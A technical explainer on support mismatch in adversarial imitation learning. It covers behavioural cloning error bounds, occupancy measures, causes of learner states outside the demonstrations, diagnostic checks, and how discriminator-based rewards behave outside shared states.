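# Support mismatch in adversarial imitation learning: detecting and repairing a learned reward when the learner leaves the demonstrated states

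## Demonstrations, visited states and the learned reward

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of an expert performing a task. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score, because nobody has to specify a reward for each move. Adversarial imitation learning trains two neural networks against each other. The policy chooses the learner's actions, and the discriminator distinguishes the expert's recorded behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator's output becomes the policy's reward. The learner may enter states that the recordings don't cover, which is a form of support mismatch. The discriminator still outputs a reward in those states, but it may be constant, arbitrary or misleading.

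As an example, a two-legged robot in a physics simulator has to walk forward. Its state, s, is a list of perhaps seventeen numbers giving the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the speeds of all of these. Its action, a, is the set of six torques its motors apply at that step. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For a robot, the policy is usually a network that outputs an average action, to which the program adds random noise. An episode is one run from a starting pose to a fall or a time limit. The expert is a controller that already makes the robot walk well, and the demonstrations are four of its episodes, stored as state-action pairs.

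Adversarial methods also need reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. A policy's value is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) treats as the effective planning horizon. At γ = 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps.

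### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest use of the four episodes is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions. Training adjusts the network's weights until the torques it outputs for each recorded state come close to the recorded ones. The robot does not move during training.

A cloned policy's small errors can compound once it controls the robot. Suppose it tilts the torso slightly further than the expert would. The next state then differs a little from every recorded one, which makes the next action a little worse, and the error grows until the robot is toppling through poses that appear in no recording. The usual name for this gap between training states and visited states is covariate shift (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Ordinary validation does not reveal it, because the held-out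 pairs also come from the expert's episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, on how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert. If the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, then the cloned policy's total cost over an episode of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

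The bound grows with T² because both the number of mistakes and the loss from each one can grow with T. In T steps along the expert's path, the learner makes about Tε mistakes. After one mistake, it may reach states it never trained on, where nothing limits its error, and it can lose every remaining step, up to T of them. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the learner makes a mistake in roughly one episode in ten, yet the bound allows an average loss of 100 steps per episode. Doubling the episode length quadruples the allowed loss. The bound is tight because in some problems the loss does grow this way.

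Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which in many problems makes the bound linear in T instead of quadratic. It runs the learner, asks the expert which action it would have taken in each state the learner visited, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. If ε now measures mistakes in the learner's own states, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert acts from then on, the excess cost is at most uTε. u is small for a robot that can regain its balance in a few steps, but it may be as large as T for one that cannot get up after a fall, which makes the bound quadratic again.

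In later theory, the effect of the horizon depends on the setting. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss needs only linear dependence on the horizon when the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. In its experiment on Walker2d, a standard simulated walker, the learner's normalised shortfall did not grow with episode length. For continuous actions such as torques, however, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructed stable systems with smooth, deterministic experts where cloning does much worse. In these systems, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the demonstrations has an execution error that exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor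 exponential in the horizon.

These results are compatible. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues requires the learner to match the expert in a probabilistic distance, which Simchowitz and colleagues argue is infeasible for deterministic policies with continuous actions. The exponential growth is a worst case. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid it, and the construction used to prove it can fail for policies that commit to several actions at a time. An ordinary benchmark walker may be far from this worst case. Imperfect experts create a separate difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the recorded expert errs at random and the learner has to match its error-free version, the number of demonstrations that offline learning needs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

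T²ε is therefore an upper bound under particular assumptions, not a prediction for a given robot. The amount of data matters at least as much. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) studied how many actions a robot should execute before observing again. It found that compounding errors had a substantial effect in the most data-limited setting but only a secondary effect with moderate to large datasets. The walking robot, with only four episodes, is data-limited.

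### Where a policy spends its time

The occupancy measure turns "the states a policy visits" into something one can compare. For state-action pairs it is

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π), with t running from 0 to infinity.

The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that the policy π spends in state s taking action a. Summing over actions gives the share for the state alone. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omits this factor, which changes only the scale. In a continuous state space, the shares become densities.

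Suppose the learner falls at step 20 of every episode and the simulation continues with it lying on the floor. With γ = 0.99, the steps from 20 onwards make up 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, of the learner's occupancy measure, even though it walked acceptably for the first 20 steps.

A policy's discounted total reward is its average reward under its occupancy measure, ρ_π, multiplied by 1/(1−γ), so policies with the same occupancy measure have the same total under any reward function, including the expert's unknown one. Each valid occupancy measure over state-action pairs also corresponds to exactly one policy, a result that Ho and Ermon take from earlier work. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure, ρ_E, therefore reproduces the expert's policy.

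The support of an occupancy measure is the set of points where it is positive. For the expert's states, this is {s : ρ_E(s) > 0}, and the support over state-action pairs is defined the same way. A robot that is in one of the expert's poses but applies a torque the expert would never apply is inside the support over states but outside the support over pairs.

Discussions of failed imitation runs often use "the expert's support" for three different things. The first is the true support, which contains everything the expert would visit if it ran forever from all its starting poses. Nobody observes this directly. The second is the finite set of demonstrated points that the experimenter has. Ho and Ermon used about 50 state-action pairs per expert episode, so four episodes of the walking robot would give about 200 points in a 23-dimensional space. They observe that, in a large environment, most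 of the expert's estimated occupancy values are then exactly zero. A learner that matched this estimate exactly could never visit the missing pairs, even though they are missing only for lack of data.

A trained network interpolates, however, so its output is still sensible in a neighbourhood around the demonstrated points. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists this as a benefit of imitation, since a learned policy can handle situations that are missing from the expert's data but similar to it in structure. Further from the demonstrations, a cloned policy may produce actions with no basis in them, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning from Observation*. The neighbourhood has no sharp edge. Its extent depends on the network, the training and the input features, and may differ between the policy and the discriminator.

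An expert may occasionally trip and catch itself without doing so in any of the four recorded episodes. A learner that trips and recovers in the same way is then inside the expert's true support but far from every demonstrated point, and possibly outside the discriminator's neighbourhood. More recordings of the same expert would fix this, but they would not help with a learner lying on its back, because the expert never enters that state.

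### The adversarial loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, is the method that Ho and Ermon built on occupancy matching. It needs no further access to the expert once the demonstrations exist, but it does need a simulator or a robot in which the learner can practise. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. GAIL looks for a policy and a discriminator that solve

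min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

E_expert and E_learner are averages over ρ_E and ρ_π. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the method favours randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks. Their paper labels the learner 1 and the expert 0, so its formulas swap D and 1 − D relative to those here. Santana notes that most modern implementations use the labels adopted here. Anyone reading a training log needs to check the convention first, because a discriminator output of 0.9 has opposite meanings under the two.

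Training repeats four steps:

1. Roll out the policy. The learner runs for some episodes and the program stores the state-action pairs it visits. Early on, these are mostly stumbles.
2. Train the discriminator. It receives pairs from the demonstrations with the label 1 and the learner's pairs with the label 0, and takes gradient steps that raise D on the former and lower it on the latter.
3. Compute pseudo-rewards. A fixed formula, in GAIL −log(1 − D(s, a)), turns the discriminator's output at each pair the learner visited into a reward.
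4. Update the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions that led to high pseudo-rewards more likely. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can change in one step.

The demonstrations stay fixed, but the learner collects new data every round. The policy update uses the learned reward only at states the learner has visited, even if the demonstrations contain no similar states.

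Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance at every dataset size they tried. On a 3D humanoid, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent, while GAIL equalled the expert with every dataset. Cloning did well on the walker once it had enough data, and it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much simulated practice as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

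Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the advantage. For cloning, they derive a loss that can grow as 1/(1−γ)², the square of the effective horizon. A small error in the actions can grow by one factor of the horizon when it becomes a difference in visited states, and by another when that difference becomes lost reward. GAIL compares occupancy measures directly, so the quantity it minimises already includes the difference in visited states, and only one factor remains. They add that this does not make GAIL better overall. The GAIL bound also assumes that training has brought ρ_π close to ρ_E. A learner that spends 82 per cent of its time on the floor has not met that condition, and the bound does not establish whether the pseudo-reward will lead it back to the demonstrated states.

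Many variants drop the actions, which recordings of people or animals rarely include. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) describes a discriminator D(s) that takes single states as input. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) instead use transitions, D(s, s′), where s′ is the next state, and remark that matching states alone may fail on cyclic tasks. For example, if the state contains only poses, a forward walking gait and the same gait played backwards visit the same states and differ only in their order.

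*AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, applies the transition version to simulated characters that learn from motion clips, and adds a separate reward for the task, such as reaching a target. Its discriminator is trained towards a score of 1 on the clips and −1 on the learner's motion, so the score is not a probability. The discriminator receives selected features, such as joint rotations and the positions of hands and feet, instead of the full state, so support here means support in the space of those inputs.

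### The two directions of mismatch

Write S_E for the support of ρ_E and S_π for the support of ρ_π. They can fail to coincide in two ways:

- S_π \ S_E, the states the learner visits that lie outside the expert's support. For the walking robot these are the stumbles, the falls and the time on the floor.
- S_E \ S_π, the states in the expert's support that the learner never reaches. These might be the fast, steady strides that the expert settles into after its first few seconds.

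Applying these definitions to real policies requires a tolerance. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions gives a tiny probability to almost every state the robot could physically reach, so S_π, taken literally, would contain nearly all of those states. "Outside the support" therefore means "where the distribution has negligible weight", and whoever reports a mismatch has to say what counts as negligible.

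Either kind of mismatch can occur alone. A learner that has mastered the expert's gait but still jitters around it visits states outside the demonstrations while covering all the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrations include several gaits and the learner copies only the slowest, it misses demonstrated states without adding new ones. With *AMP*, the learner may be unable to reproduce some expert transitions, because a human actor's movements can be physically impossible for the simulated body.

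More often, the learner both visits states outside the expert's support and misses states inside it. An occupancy measure sums to one, so a robot that spends more of its time on the floor spends less of it walking, and a robot that always falls at step 20 never reaches the poses that follow step 20 in the demonstrations. The main concern below is the states the learner visits outside the expert's support, because there the policy collects pseudo-rewards from a discriminator with no expert example nearby.

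## Why the learner visits states the expert never showed

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe GAIL as a response to the covariate shift of behavioural cloning. Its learner practises in the environment, so it can recover from mistakes instead of compounding them. Adversarially trained learners still end up in states that the demonstrations do not contain. GAIL usually starts from a policy that does not reach states near the expert's, and training has to bring it there. In some set-ups, the learner's motors, body or sensors also prevent it from matching the expert exactly.

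### What the error bounds assume

The usual argument for GAIL's resistance to drift rests on two bounds from Xu and colleagues. Both limit the value gap V_E − V_π, the amount by which the expert's value exceeds the learner's:

- Cloning: V_E − V_π ≤ 2√2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²
- GAIL: V_E − V_π ≤ C √ε / (1 − γ)

R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and C is a constant that does not depend on the horizon. For cloning, ε is the divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. For GAIL, ε is a divergence between their occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the cloning bound is about 283 and the GAIL bound is C. The largest possible gap is 200, so the cloning bound is uninformative here.

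The GAIL bound is small only when the learner nearly matches the expert. If the learner's and expert's occupancy measures do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises reaches its maximum, log 2, and the bound rises to about 83C.

A second theorem by Xu and colleagues divides the error into parts:

V_E − V_π ≤ ‖r‖_D / (1 − γ) × (Appr + Estm + ε̂)

Appr is the approximation error, the mismatch that remains even for the best policy available to the learner. Estm is the estimation error, which comes from using a finite number of samples. ε̂ is the optimisation error, which measures how far training falls short of the best available policy. The factor ‖r‖_D is smaller when the true reward is easier to build from the available discriminators. Xu and colleagues took ε̂ as given in the theorem and left the analysis of policy training to later work.

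The theorem assumes that the expert and the learner share an environment, but its three error terms also help to sort the causes of mismatch. More training can reduce optimisation error and more demonstrations can reduce estimation error, though neither removes approximation error.

More recent theory does account for how much practice training takes. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, still described the benefits of online interaction as poorly understood, and proved near-optimal bounds on how much practice a method needs when it learns a model of the environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved that their algorithm's error shrinks roughly as 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of expert episodes.

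This guarantee does not apply to ordinary GAIL. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues deliberately seeks out unfamiliar states by adding a bonus to the estimated value of state-action pairs it is uncertain about from earlier data. Its final policy picks one of the K trained policies at random for each episode, and the bound applies to their average. Many early episodes can therefore lie far from the demonstrations without violating the bound.

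### An untrained policy and exploration noise

In the standard procedure described in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), the policy starts with random weights, so the walking robot applies arbitrary torques at first and falls within a few steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from the expert.

The learner also reaches new states as it improves. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that a policy update may lead to states that neither the expert nor the previous policy visited, and that random exploration adds more. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk with AMP and stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, but kept training the discriminator. The rewards still varied widely with the policy fixed, but they varied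 less when policy updates stopped later. The team attributes this decline to growing overlap between the learner's and the expert's supports. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the overlap from the amount of training.

Exploration noise can outlast this early phase. Suppose the expert always applies the same torques in a given state, while the learner applies those torques on average but adds Gaussian noise. The noisy torques almost never equal the expert's exactly, so the learner stays outside the expert's support over state-action pairs. The noise may also push it into new states. To separate the two effects, one can run the learner on its average action. If the states it visits then move closer to the demonstrated states, the noise caused part of the gap.

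### Too few demonstrations

A learner can behave like the expert and still visit states that are missing from the recorded demonstrations. If the experimenter keeps only every twentieth step of a 1,000-step episode, 19 out of 20 states in a perfect copy of that episode fall between the recorded ones. A discriminator that generalises well will accept these states, but one that has memorised the recorded states may classify them as the learner's and lower their reward, which drives the policy away from good states. In a toy problem in *Random Expert Distillation* (2019), a discriminator with too many parameters gradually overfitted the demonstrations in this way.

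*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial losses make a method depend heavily on how well the demonstrations cover the task. Researchers commonly try to use fewer demonstrations, which makes this worse. In Xu and colleagues' theorem, one part of the estimation error falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, so halving that part takes four times as many samples. Training longer on the same samples does not reduce it.

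The experimenter can check whether there are too few demonstrations by keeping one expert episode out of training. If the discriminator also gives that episode low scores, at least some of the learner's apparent novelty comes from the lack of data.

### Different action limits

Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low speed limit that imitates a faster one. Suppose the walking robot's motors produce only 60 per cent of the expert's torque. It may be able to hold every pose in the recordings but never reach the speeds of the expert's fastest strides. Because the state includes speeds, these strides then belong to S_E \ S_π, the part of the expert's support that the learner misses. The learner's slower strides may lie outside the expert's support.

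A more capable learner can have the same problem. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, trained agents to reach a goal on a grid where the expert and the learner had different sets of moves. If the expert can only move horizontally and vertically while the learner can also move diagonally, the discriminator can penalise diagonal moves even where they are the best choice. Pairs of consecutive states made the two agents especially easy to tell apart, because each pair shows which move the agent made.

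Żołna and colleagues found that the discriminator was much more likely to give low scores to pairs of states close together in time when the learner and expert had different action sets. One of their alternatives is to use pairs separated by a random time gap, which still show the direction of travel but make individual moves harder to recognise. Low scores for single steps combined with better scores over longer gaps therefore suggest different action limits. In a robot, torques that repeatedly reach their maximum are another sign.

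### Different dynamics and bodies

The same action can have different effects on two robots. Burnwal and colleagues give reasons such as mechanical faults, a low battery, surface friction and a heavier load, and consider it impractical to assume identical dynamics even for two robots of the same make. The effects can also differ because the robots have different bodies. The demonstrations then contain transitions that the learner cannot reproduce with any action.

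Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022) illustrate the problem on a grid in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*. The expert moves diagonally from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, while the learner can only move horizontally or vertically. By following a staircase path, the learner can visit every cell the expert visited, plus some neighbouring ones. However, each expert transition changes both coordinates, while each learner transition changes only one. A discriminator D(s, s′) with enough capacity can learn this difference and classify every transition correctly. It then gives a good staircase and a bad route equally low scores, so its output no longer helps the learner choose between them.

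The solution of Gangwani and colleagues is an intermediary policy called the advisor. It works as follows:

1. In each recorded expert state, the advisor chooses an action that is possible in the learner's environment.
2. A separate network, trained beforehand on the expert's transitions with the method from *Random Expert Distillation*, scores how close the resulting transition is to them.
3. Training makes the advisor more likely to choose actions with high scores.
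4. The learner then imitates the expert's states paired with the advisor's actions, using adversarial training.

On the grid, the advisor moves right or up from a diagonal cell because those moves bring it closest to the expert's next cell. The closeness score is necessary because the more direct objective, the log probability of the transition under the expert, is minus infinity for every impossible transition and so would rank all of the advisor's choices equally.

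The advisor trains only on expert states and looks only one step ahead, so when used alone it drifts in the same way as a cloned policy. On the simulated walker with doubled mass, the advisor alone earned 7 per cent of the expert's return, while the learner that imitated it earned 50 per cent. The learner also has to return from states the advisor was not trained on, such as the cells beside the diagonal.

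Gangwani and colleagues tested the method, AILO, on five simulated bodies. For each body, they doubled the learner's mass, halved its gravity or doubled its joint friction, making 15 settings in total. The main baseline was GAIfO, the transition-matching method of Torabi and colleagues. The table shows selected returns as fractions of the expert's return in its own environment, with averages calculated from the full results. The last column is for a policy trained directly on the true reward in the learner's environment.

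| Learner's environment | GAIfO | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, double friction | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Walker, double mass | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Walker, half gravity | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Ant, half gravity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Humanoid, double mass | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Average of all 15 settings | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The advisor helped on average, but unevenly. Gangwani and colleagues count AILO as best or joint best in seven settings and GAIfO in three. I2L, an earlier method in which the learner imitates its own most expert-like trajectories, was best or joint best in five and averaged 0.51. On the Ant with half gravity, none of the imitation methods earned more than 13 per cent of the expert's return, although training on the true reward earned 75 per cent, which shows that a much better policy was possible under the changed physics.

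If the learner's states overlap with the expert's but a discriminator continues to separate their transitions almost perfectly, the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's transitions.

### Different sensors

The expert and the learner may also observe the same situation differently. If the learner's tilt sensor reads three degrees too high, all its recorded states are shifted, and a discriminator could identify the learner by that shift alone. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, in which the expert and learner have no observations in common. For example, a doctor may diagnose from expensive scans while the learner must use cheaper devices. The paper assumes that each set of observations fully determines the underlying state, so every expert policy has an equivalent for the learner. This assumption fails if the learner's sensors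 omit something the expert relied on.

The demonstrations contain only the expert's type of observation, not the learner's. To link the two, Cai and colleagues run an imperfect auxiliary policy, π₁, and record both types. The learner's discriminator trains on these recordings instead of the demonstrations, with each pair weighted by ρ_E / ρ_π₁ so that expert-like behaviour counts for more. This fails for pairs that the expert visits but π₁ never does, because ρ_π₁ is zero there, which makes the ratio infinite and leaves no recording to weight.

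Cai and colleagues therefore divide the state-action pairs into three sets:

- The latent demonstration, H = supp(ρ_E) \ supp(ρ_π₁), contains expert pairs that the auxiliary policy never produced.
- The observed demonstration, O = supp(ρ_E) ∩ supp(ρ_π₁), contains expert pairs that it did produce.
- The non-expert data, N, contain everything outside supp(ρ_E).

They define support mismatch as the case where H is not empty. This is the "missed expert states" direction of mismatch, measured against the auxiliary policy's data instead of the final learner's. To show it, they plotted 20 expert and 20 auxiliary episodes from two simulated tasks with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping near neighbours close together. Some dense regions of expert data contained no auxiliary data.

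IWRE adds a second classifier that marks which expert-like pairs are already in O. When the two classifiers together suggest that the learner has found part of H, IWRE requests the expert's kind of observation for that moment, checks the label and retrains on it. The pseudo-reward can then lead the learner towards expert behaviour that the auxiliary policy missed.

IWRE performed best on six of the eight tasks, which comprised three Atari games and five simulated bodies. Weighting alone hardly improved on π₁. Part of the difference may come from the extra observations, which the weighted version did not receive in the main comparison. When Cai and colleagues gave the weighted version randomly chosen extra observations on the simulated bodies, it improved on three of the five but still did worse than IWRE. New t-SNE plots showed that exploration had extended IWRE's data to almost all the dense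 expert regions, but had also put some of it outside the expert's distribution.

### Old states in the replay buffer

GAIL discards its old samples after each round, which is wasteful. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) keeps them in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on them. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) points out that the discriminator then compares the expert with the buffer instead of the current policy.

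Suppose the walking robot falls in each of its first 400 rounds and never again, and every round adds the same amount of data to the buffer. After 1,000 rounds, falls still account for up to 40 per cent of the buffer. A mismatch measured on the buffer would apply to the old policies but no longer to the current one. Weighting each sample by how often the current policy would produce it would correct this. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that DAC omits these weights because they are difficult to estimate and vary greatly. DAC often works well anyway, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will match the expert.

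Chang and colleagues instead keep a weighted collection of all the policies trained so far and reduce the weight of older ones by a fixed proportion each round. If that proportion is 10 per cent, data from 20 rounds ago keep about 12 per cent of their original weight. Their method outperformed DAC on a standard set of simulated control tasks, which suggests that outdated samples impair learning.

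### Telling the causes apart before training

The mismatch from a random initial policy should fade as the policy improves, and the mismatch from exploration noise fades if the noise shrinks too. Old states lose their influence as the program overwrites or down-weights them. A shortage of demonstrations remains until someone records more. Differences in action limits, dynamics, bodies or sensors can make an exact match impossible under any policy. Further training cannot remove that mismatch, so the experimenter has to change the equipment, the discriminator's inputs or what the learner imitates.

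| Cause | Sign during training | Check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial policy | The learner's states approach the demonstrations from round to round | Run the untrained policy and count the steps before it leaves the recorded range |
| Exploration noise | The gap narrows when the learner runs on its average action | Add the planned noise to the expert controller, if available, and see whether it still succeeds |
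| Few or sub-sampled demonstrations | The discriminator also gives low scores to an expert episode kept out of training | Measure how far the states of one expert episode lie from the nearest states in the others |
| Different action limits | Actions repeatedly reach their limits, or single steps score worse than longer gaps | Compare the recorded torques and speeds with the learner's maximum |
| Different dynamics or body | States overlap, but the discriminator still separates transitions almost perfectly | Place the learner's simulator in recorded states and search for actions that reach the next recorded state |
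| Different sensors | The discriminator separates movements that look identical from outside | Record one movement with both sets of sensors and compare the readings |
| Old states in the replay buffer | Mismatch is larger in the buffer than in fresh episodes | Calculate how many rounds of old data the buffer will hold |

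## What the discriminator's reward does outside the shared states

An ideal discriminator's reward depends only on how often the expert and the learner visit each state. A state's distance from the demonstrated states doesn't affect the reward, so a near miss and a complete failure can receive the same reward. Trained networks depart from this ideal, which sometimes helps the learner find the demonstrated states and sometimes misleads it.

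### The optimal discriminator in four regions

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced adversarial training for generators, networks that produce samples such as images. They also derived the best discriminator for a fixed generator. In imitation, the expert's states replace the real data and the learner's states replace the generated samples. With a discriminator D(s) that sees only states, and with natural logarithms, the training objective is to maximise

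Σ_s [ρ_E(s) log D(s) + ρ_π(s) log(1 − D(s))].

A discriminator with unlimited capacity can choose its output at each state independently, so each term has its own maximum. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives ρ_E(s)/D(s) = ρ_π(s)/(1 − D(s)), and therefore

D*(s) = ρ_E(s) / (ρ_E(s) + ρ_π(s)).

The logit of D* is log(D*/(1 − D*)), which simplifies to the log density ratio:

ℓ(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)).

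If the expert spends three times as much of its time in a state as the learner does, D* is 0.75 and ℓ is log 3, or about 1.1. The same derivation works for state-action pairs and for transitions.

| Who visits the state | D* | ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Between 0 and 1 | Finite |
| Learner only | 0 | −∞ |
| Expert only | 1 | +∞ |
| Neither | Undefined | Undefined |

D* varies from state to state only among the states that both the expert and the learner visit. In states that only the learner visits, D* is 0, whether the walking robot is leaning slightly too far or lying on its back. In states that only the expert visits, D* is 1, but the learner collects no reward there until it reaches them. In states that neither visits, both terms of the objective are zero, so every output is equally good. A trained network still outputs a number there, extrapolated from other states, and that number starts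 to matter when the learner's exploration reaches those states.

With finite data, the undefined region covers almost the whole space. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) proved that the optimal discriminator for a finite sample outputs, at each sampled point, the share of samples there that are real. Two samples from continuous distributions almost never coincide, so the optimal output is 1 on every expert sample, 0 on every learner sample and arbitrary everywhere else, even if the learner has copied the expert perfectly. The walking robot has 200 demonstrated pairs in a 23-dimensional space, so its discriminator has to extrapolate over nearly all of that space. Sinn and Rawat add that limiting the network's capacity or stopping training short of the optimum can reduce this effect.

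### From the log ratio to a reward

The reward assignment function sets the learner's reward for each value of ℓ. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares four common choices. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the logit itself. FAIRL is a variant of AIRL from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019). The softplus function, softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large.

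| Method | Reward from D | Reward from ℓ | Value at ℓ = 0 | Learner only (ℓ → −∞) | Expert only (ℓ → +∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | softplus(ℓ) | 0.69 | 0 | +∞ |
| AIRL | log D − log(1 − D) | ℓ | 0 | −∞ | +∞ |
| GAIL heuristic | log D | −softplus(−ℓ) | −0.69 | −∞ | 0 |
| FAIRL | (D/(1 − D)) log((1 − D)/D) | −ℓe^ℓ | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The names vary between papers: Ghasemipour and colleagues plot log D under the name GAIL.

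A real network outputs finite logits, so the shape of each reward function matters as well as its limit. Suppose a network gives two learner-only states the logits −5 and −10. Under AIRL, their rewards differ by 5. Under GAIL, their rewards are 0.0067 and 0.00005, a difference that barely affects the policy update. AIRL and the GAIL heuristic preserve differences between learner-only states, while GAIL and FAIRL nearly erase them. Preserving these differences helps only if the network extrapolates well, because the true log ratio is −∞ in both states.

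FAIRL's reward is highest at ℓ = −1, where the expert visits a state about 37 per cent as often as the learner. Where the expert visits more often than the learner, the reward is negative and falls steeply, to about −60 at ℓ = 3. A learner that reaches a new expert state can therefore receive a large penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the overall effect as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. With four demonstrations on four simulated bodies, FAIRL performed about as well as AIRL and far better than behavioural cloning. But Chirra and colleagues found that it performed poorly on both of their benchmark suites, and they suspect that the unbounded penalty destabilises training. They gave every method the same settings, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned each one, so FAIRL may need more careful tuning.

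### Learners on a line

A constructed example shows what the optimal discriminator leaves out. The states are integers, and at each step a policy can move one left, move one right or stay. The discount factor is 0.5, so the first step accounts for half of the occupancy measure, the second for a quarter and all later steps for the remaining quarter. The expert and both learners start at 0. The expert moves to +1, then to +2, and stays there. Learner one moves to −1, then to −2, and stays there, while learner two moves to −1 and stays there.

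| State | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learner one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Learner two ends up closer to the expert, but both learners have D* = 0.5 at the start and D* = 0 afterwards. GAIL therefore gives each of them a reward of log 2, or 0.693, for the first step and zero after that. AIRL and the GAIL heuristic give both a return of −∞, so they don't distinguish the learners either.

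The divergence that GAIL minimises is just as insensitive. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) averages two of these:

JSD(ρ_E, ρ_π) = ½ KL(ρ_E‖m) + ½ KL(ρ_π‖m), where m = ½(ρ_E + ρ_π).

For both learners, the half of the occupancy measure at 0 matches the expert's and adds nothing to the divergence. The other half does not overlap with the expert's and adds ½ log 2, or 0.347 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Wasserstein distance, however, differs between the learners. Half of learner one's mass has to move three places on average, so its distance is 1.5. Half of learner two's has to move 2.5 places on average, so its distance is 1.25. Rewards built on such distances would therefore favour learner two.

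A third policy, which never leaves 0, helps to locate the insensitivity. The returns below use the optimal discriminator for each learner.

| Policy | JSD | GAIL return | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner one | 0.347 | 0.693 | 1.5 |
| Learner two | 0.347 | 0.693 | 1.25 |
| Stays at 0 | 0.216 | 0.811 | 0.75 |

When a learner spends more time in a shared state, the divergence falls and the GAIL return rises. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a learner to return to a shared state if it can reach one. A learner at −2, however, earns no immediate reward for stepping to −1 and must reach 0 to receive one.

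The example also reaches a general upper limit. If p₀ is the shared distribution of starting states, every state occupancy measure has the form ρ = (1 − γ)p₀ + γq, where q covers all later steps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is jointly convex, so the divergence between two such mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts:

JSD(ρ_E, ρ_π) ≤ (1 − γ) × 0 + γ JSD(q_E, q_π) ≤ γ log 2.

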